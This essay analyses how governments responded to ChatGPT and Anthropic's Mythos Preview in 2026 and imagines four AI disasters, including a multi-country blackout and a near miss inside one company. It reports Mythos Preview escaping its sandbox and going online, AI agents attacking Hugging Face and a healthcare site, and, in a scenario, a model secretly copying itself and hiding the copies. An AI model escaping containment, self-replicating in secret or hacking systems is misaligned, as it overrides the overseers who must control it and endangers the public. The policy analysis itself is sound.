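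ChatGPT reached about 100 million users in two months and showed politicians how far language models had advanced. During 2023, thousands of researchers signed open letters about the risks of AI, and EU legislators added rules for general-purpose models to the AI Act, which they were already negotiating. Britain invited governments to a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union issued the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023, 336 days after ChatGPT's release.

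The declaration did well on membership, because the United States and China both joined it. The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. But they accepted no legal duties and promised little beyond studying the risks together and meeting again. The more lasting results were national AI safety institutes, which Britain and the United States announced that week and other countries set up later.

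The seven conditions would have predicted roughly this outcome. ChatGPT had done no serious damage in any country, so no government had an accident to explain. Most governments saw ChatGPT as at least as much an opportunity as a danger. The Council of Europe had begun work on its AI convention before ChatGPT appeared.

### What governments did after Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Mythos Preview model was a more specific warning. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, Anthropic said AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave the model only to selected partners, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so they could repair their own systems first.

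This worried security experts, according to Just Security, because Mythos Preview could turn a flaw into a working attack by itself, potentially within minutes or hours. Attackers had previously exploited only 5 to 6 per cent of discovered flaws, because building an attack takes time and skill. The Miami Herald reported that Anthropic expected other developers to release similar models within roughly 18 months, so governments had some idea of how long they had to prepare.

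| Date in 2026 | Days after the announcement | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| 13–15 May | 36–38 | The US and Chinese presidents agree to hold talks on AI |
| 29 May | 52 | G7 digital ministers praise voluntary reporting by developers and plan talks on comparing risk assessments |
| 12 June | 66 | The United States bars foreign nationals from two newer Anthropic models |
| 17 June | 71 | G7 leaders ask officials to discuss AI risks and share information |
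| 22 June | 76 | Cyber security agencies of five English-speaking countries publish advice |
| 25–26 August | 140–141 | Security ministers of the same five countries discuss which models may need extra scrutiny |
| 25 September | 171 | The United States and China agree to set up a channel for AI incidents |

Only the US order of 12 June clearly had legal force, and it applied to a company. The other steps were talks, advice and political commitments.

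News reports made some of them sound stronger than they were. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* said the leaders had pledged closer coordination on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI. The original text, the G7's *Leaders’ Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), is mostly about trade and economic imbalances. In its one paragraph on AI, the leaders asked finance ministers and central bankers to "further discuss" opportunities and risks, and a group of cyber experts to share more information "as appropriate". The G7 called for a convention nine days after the Chernobyl accident in 1986.

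The joint warning from the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, was more urgent in tone. The heads of its cyber security agencies wrote that AI would transform hacking in months, not years. But they advised company boards to repair software faster and replace unsupported systems, and did not propose any new duties for governments.

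### From a shared danger to a contest for access

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the company received the order of 12 June at 5:21 in the afternoon, with no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had shown officials a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, one of the two models affected, and it considered the weakness minor. Because the order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own employees, the company switched off both models for all customers.

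The European Union spent weeks negotiating access to Mythos, then lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The US Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on 30 June, less than three weeks after imposing them.

G7 leaders met at Évian three days after the order. The head of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, told them it was in everyone's "mutual interest" for European citizens and companies to use the best models safely, as The National (2026) reported. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned of "non-cooperation between democracies", according to Al-Monitor (2026). The leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to American models, though their economic statement does not mention it.

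Governments that feared Mythos also wanted it, because a model that finds software flaws for attackers also finds them for defenders. This is a large difference from 1986, when no country wanted Chernobyl's fallout. For a European minister in June 2026, getting access to Mythos was more urgent than writing rules, and only the US government could grant it.

The agreement with China came out of a separate process. On 19 May, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) announced the planned talks. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes the plan as a promise to end a two-year freeze, and says the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, counted future talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements. The two countries held the first session in September as part of their trade negotiations, according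 to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two governments agreed on the incident channel during President Xi's state visit to Washington, which ended on 25 September.

That was 171 days after the Mythos announcement, only 18 days longer than states had needed for the 1986 conventions. But Mythos was at most part of the cause. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in the meantime, and *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) describes a further wave of alarm that began on 8 September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that both it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Amodei's essay followed four days later. The two governments were responding to accumulated warnings, and their agreement set up a means of communication between the two countries.

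Governments retreated at the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly* that language on AI-related nuclear risks disappeared from the final draft.

### Four imagined disasters

Neither real event caused mass harm, so they cannot show what governments would do after an event that did. The scenarios below are set in December 2026, and the developer is American wherever it can be identified. All the scores and forecasts are judgements, and a reader who knows one of the fields well might change several of them.

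| Condition | Blackout in several countries | Epidemic with a disputed AI role | Loss of control inside one company | Slow psychological harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing institution | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Clear attribution | Partial | Absent | Present | Partial |
| Cross-border harm | Present | Present | Absent | Partial |
| Political alignment | Partial | Absent | Absent | Partial |
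| Available solution | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Visibility | Present | Present | Absent | Partial |
| A state that answers | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Two rows are the same for every event because they describe the preparations governments have already made, which do not depend on the disaster. Several bodies could host part of a treaty negotiation, and rules on reporting exist, but no organisation has both a mandate for the negotiation and a draft treaty.

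### A week without power

In an imagined, larger version of the earlier German blackout, the escaped American agent also reaches power grids in Poland, South Korea and parts of northern China. The power stays off for a week, and old people die in unheated homes.

This is the scenario closest to Chernobyl. The damage is visible to everyone and affects several countries, including one of the two whose participation matters most. Attribution would be only partial because the evidence would be in the company's own logs. Washington would probably help with the investigation but blame the company. The American and Chinese governments would both want earlier warnings next time, but neither would want to stop its own developers.

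States could plausibly adopt at most two short binding conventions within five months. The first would be the AI accident convention, which obliges governments to warn each other. The second would cover assistance, and it could be more useful than the 1986 convention it is modelled on. Grid operators would need spare transformers, engineers and security staff from abroad, and a treaty could settle in advance who pays these workers and whether they can be sued or prosecuted abroad for mistakes.

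That is the upper limit. A joint declaration and a wider version of the US-China channel seem more likely, because diplomats would begin without a draft or an agreed forum. However, the Five Eyes agencies note that operational systems often have long update cycles, so many power grids would still have the same flaw months after power was restored. This could help the diplomats by giving governments a continuing reason to negotiate, which the Rhine states lacked once the river had carried the Sandoz chemicals away.

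Governments would postpone compulsory testing before release, inspections of data centres, compensation and any limit on training. Some would pass national laws on these subjects much sooner.

### An epidemic of uncertain origin

A new virus kills 200,000 people in thirty countries. Some scientists think its genes show signs of engineering, and others think it evolved naturally. Police in one country discover that a former biology student had asked a chatbot many questions about viruses.

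It would be reasonable to suspect AI. According to Herzog and colleagues, several leading developers have restricted their models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make chemical or biological weapons. But those restrictions are not evidence that a model helped anyone. Investigators would have to show that the student made the virus, and then that the chatbot gave him something he could not easily have found elsewhere. Governments never agreed on the first of these questions for COVID-19, and here they would have to agree on both.

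The World Health Organization could declare an international emergency within days, but its recommendations would not be binding, and it has no authority over AI companies. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia each have a veto.

Within five months, governments could at most agree on an expert inquiry and a non-binding statement. The statement might ask companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. States that disagreed about the chatbot could still support that request, because the checks would make engineered viruses harder to produce with or without AI. Governments would postpone any treaty on what AI models may know or say about biology, and any agreement to let foreign investigators read a company's chat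 logs.

### A near miss inside one company

Engineers discover that an unreleased model has been copying itself to other computers within the company for weeks and hiding the copies. They shut it down, and nobody outside the company is harmed.

Something similar has already happened on a smaller scale. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that Anthropic disclosed that Mythos Preview had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where the company was testing it. The model connected to the internet and posted details of what it had done. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) argue in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that policymakers should view the model mainly as a loss-of-control risk, not just as a tool criminals might misuse.

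Governments mostly took the other view. The G7 digital ministers' declaration of May 2026 discusses design flaws, security weaknesses and malicious users. The leaders' statement in June focuses on the financial system, and the Five Eyes agencies' text focuses on hackers. None of the three mentions losing control of a model.

The company in the scenario would know exactly what had happened, so the scenario meets the test for attribution. But other governments would know only if the company told them, and some would suspect it of exaggerating to advertise its product. Within five months, one could expect at most a message through the US-China channel, a shared testing method from the national AI institutes and a promise by developers to disclose such incidents. A binding duty to report near misses would take longer, even though it would be most valuable before anyone had been hurt.

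Three Mile Island is the closest precedent, and the guidelines that eventually followed it proved useful after Chernobyl. The ozone hole suggests how a near miss could achieve more. It led to a strong treaty before anyone could identify individual victims, partly because scientists from different countries could check the measurements. An AI company could similarly let foreign institutes reproduce its model's behaviour. But the American order of June 2026 shut out foreign testers, and Chatham House warned that restricting their access weakens the evidence governments need in a shared crisis.

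### Psychological harm without a date

Over several years, studies in many countries find that heavy use of companion chatbots has caused depression or delusions in millions of people. No single case is remarkable, and the companies dispute how much of the harm is their fault.

A five-month deadline hardly makes sense here, because nobody can say when the five months begin. A very persuasive study might supply a start date, as the US Surgeon General's report on smoking did in January 1964. World Health Organization members adopted a binding treaty on tobacco 39 years later, in May 2003. By then many governments had their own laws on tobacco advertising and smoking in public places.

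Governments would likely start with a declaration, and part of one already exists. In May 2026, the G7 digital ministers supported common principles for protecting minors online and listed "manipulative simulated interactions" among the risks. Within five months of a major study, governments could extend such principles to adults and fund joint research. They would postpone any binding rules on product design, access to the companies' data and compensation for users.

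Even principles for children caused some friction at the Évian summit. Some European members wanted stronger protection for minors, which irritated the United States, according to Al-Monitor. The leaders settled on asking technology companies to provide safe and "age-appropriate experiences".

### How a response goes wrong

A government can ban a product in an afternoon, as the United States showed in June 2026, so national controls will usually arrive before a treaty, but they can also make a treaty harder to negotiate. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, says that the American order strengthened other G7 members' desire for their own technology, and that they are directing hundreds of billions of dollars towards independence. If they succeed, a later treaty will have to restrain developers in more countries. The German Marshall Fund's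 *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* predicts that similar conflicts will recur unless Europe and the United States create a forum to handle them.

Controls can also help a treaty, because a state that controls access to something valuable can offer that access to countries that join. The "trusted partners" scheme is a small example. But Bitter points out that the G7's framework leaves China out, so the scheme would reward countries that are already American allies.

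A disaster may also set rivals against each other before anyone knows the cause. At the Five Country Ministerial (2026), interior and security ministers listed attacks on critical infrastructure among the tactics of hostile states and said that AI was amplifying them. Ministers who think this way would probably suspect Russia or China first if the power failed in their countries. OpenAI took five days after Hugging Face's announcement to admit that its agents were responsible. In a blackout of that length, a government could sanction or launch a cyberattack on a country that had done nothing, and proof of an accident would come too late to restore trust. The US-China channel may be most useful before the cause is known, even if a government uses it only to deny responsibility.

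If governments adopt a treaty on accident warnings, their leaders can tell voters that they have acted, and pressure for anything stronger may fade. This may have happened after Chernobyl, though governments were so opposed to international rules on their reactors that a treaty on plant safety might have taken just as long without the warning treaty.

A narrow treaty is more likely to lead to further rules if it includes a procedure for strengthening it. The Montreal Protocol at first required only partial cuts in CFCs, but its parties can tighten existing cuts by a decision that binds all of them without new ratifications, as they first did in 1990. The United States and China would be unlikely to give other states that power over AI, but an accident convention could at least commit its parties to meet within a year to consider rules on testing.

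Finally, a disaster may do too much harm for governments to negotiate a treaty quickly. If AI agents took over the internet, as Amodei fears, officials would lose many of the systems they use for communication and payments, and their first concern would be food, water and public order. Even the contact points in an accident convention would need a backup way to communicate, such as satellite telephones. A treaty might come years later, among governments with very different interests from today's.

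### Hoping for a warning shot

Some people who want strict rules on AI say openly that they hope for a disaster of the right size. John Sherman, a former director of public engagement at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, said, "I hope something bad happens, and it's undeniable that AI caused it." The reasoning is that the danger seems abstract, so officials will not take it seriously until they have seen real harm. Russell's unnamed executive made a similar prediction. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues more cautiously that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis.

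Sherman's wish addresses only attribution, not the other conditions. The imagined epidemic would not meet that condition, and a blackout might meet it but still produce a declaration rather than a treaty. Nobody can choose the size of the disaster either, and it would have to be large enough to frighten the leading governments but still leave them able to negotiate.

The best-known reply comes from Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at MIT, who told *WIRED* in June 2026 that almost everyone in the field can agree that "AI doesn't need a Chernobyl moment". *Top AI Researchers Terrified of a "Chernobyl Moment"* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the remark, and Landymore notes that Casper did not explain the comparison. Landymore interprets it to mean that a catastrophe could turn the public against AI and stifle its development, as Chernobyl did with nuclear power.

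The rest of Casper's statement suggests a different concern. He described AI as a technology whose harms are global and whose new capabilities eventually spread, which is a reason for countries to cooperate. Neither reading contradicts the prediction that a disaster would lead to a treaty. Casper was saying that the field should not need a disaster, and a person could agree with him while still expecting governments to wait for one.

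The main disagreement is whether governments will act without a disaster. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges them to ban superintelligence instead of waiting for "another warning shot", which implies that at least one has already happened. In *Statement*, a response from the campaign group the Future of Life Institute to speeches at the United Nations that September, Aguirre (2026) welcomes world leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but says the situation requires practical solutions. Koh and Walton likewise treat the executives' warnings as enough reason to begin legal work.

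The events of 2026 partly support both sides. Governments responded before anyone had died, and the United States and China agreed on a channel that had seemed unlikely a year earlier. But Miotti and Sherman both want development slowed, and the two countries agreed on nothing that would do that.

Small incidents may even make governments less responsive. Bhardwaj's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* mentions a rogue AI that hacked a government healthcare website in Australia. A few years ago, that would have sounded like the warning shot people were waiting for. If such incidents become routine, officials may treat them as ordinary cybercrime and wait for something worse before acting.

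People may also disagree about what a disaster means. Franzen is less worried about AI killing everyone than about people using it to oppress and kill others. After a catastrophic AI-assisted attack, someone with his view could conclude that governments should pursue the attackers, while Sherman would see the attack as evidence for restraining the technology. The same event would then produce support for two quite different treaties.

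### Preparing first

A third group wants to prepare whether or not a disaster comes. Herzog and colleagues propose a standing forum where developers and outside security experts would jointly decide which new capabilities need closer scrutiny or limits. They argue that companies usually notice serious risks long before governments can respond. More than 100 experts had met at Asilomar in California on 8 and 9 April, by coincidence just after the Mythos announcement. The organisers later adopted seven principles on AI and nuclear and biological weapons, including that AI must not start or authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

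Bhardwaj looks instead to companies, and thinks the largest AI firms could learn from how the nuclear industry regulated itself. He describes these firms as hostages of one another, because one firm's recklessness can harm them all. American plant operators created an inspection body within months of Three Mile Island. But unlike AI companies, they were not racing each other to build a more powerful product.

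The main objection to preparation is that governments can ignore it. The IAEA's guidelines on nuclear accidents remained voluntary until Chernobyl, so rules drafted in advance may still not become law until a disaster happens. Supporters can answer that preparation is useful whether Sherman or Miotti is right. A draft will help determine what governments adopt after the disaster if Sherman is right, and they can use it now if Miotti is.

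Preparation also has a drawback, because diplomats in a hurry tend to adopt whatever is ready. In 1986 the ready texts dealt with warnings and assistance, not with reactor safety. If experts prepare only an accident convention, governments will probably adopt only that. Anyone who hopes that a disaster will lead to limits on AI training needs an equally finished text on limits, with a method of checking compliance that Washington and Beijing have already had time to examine.
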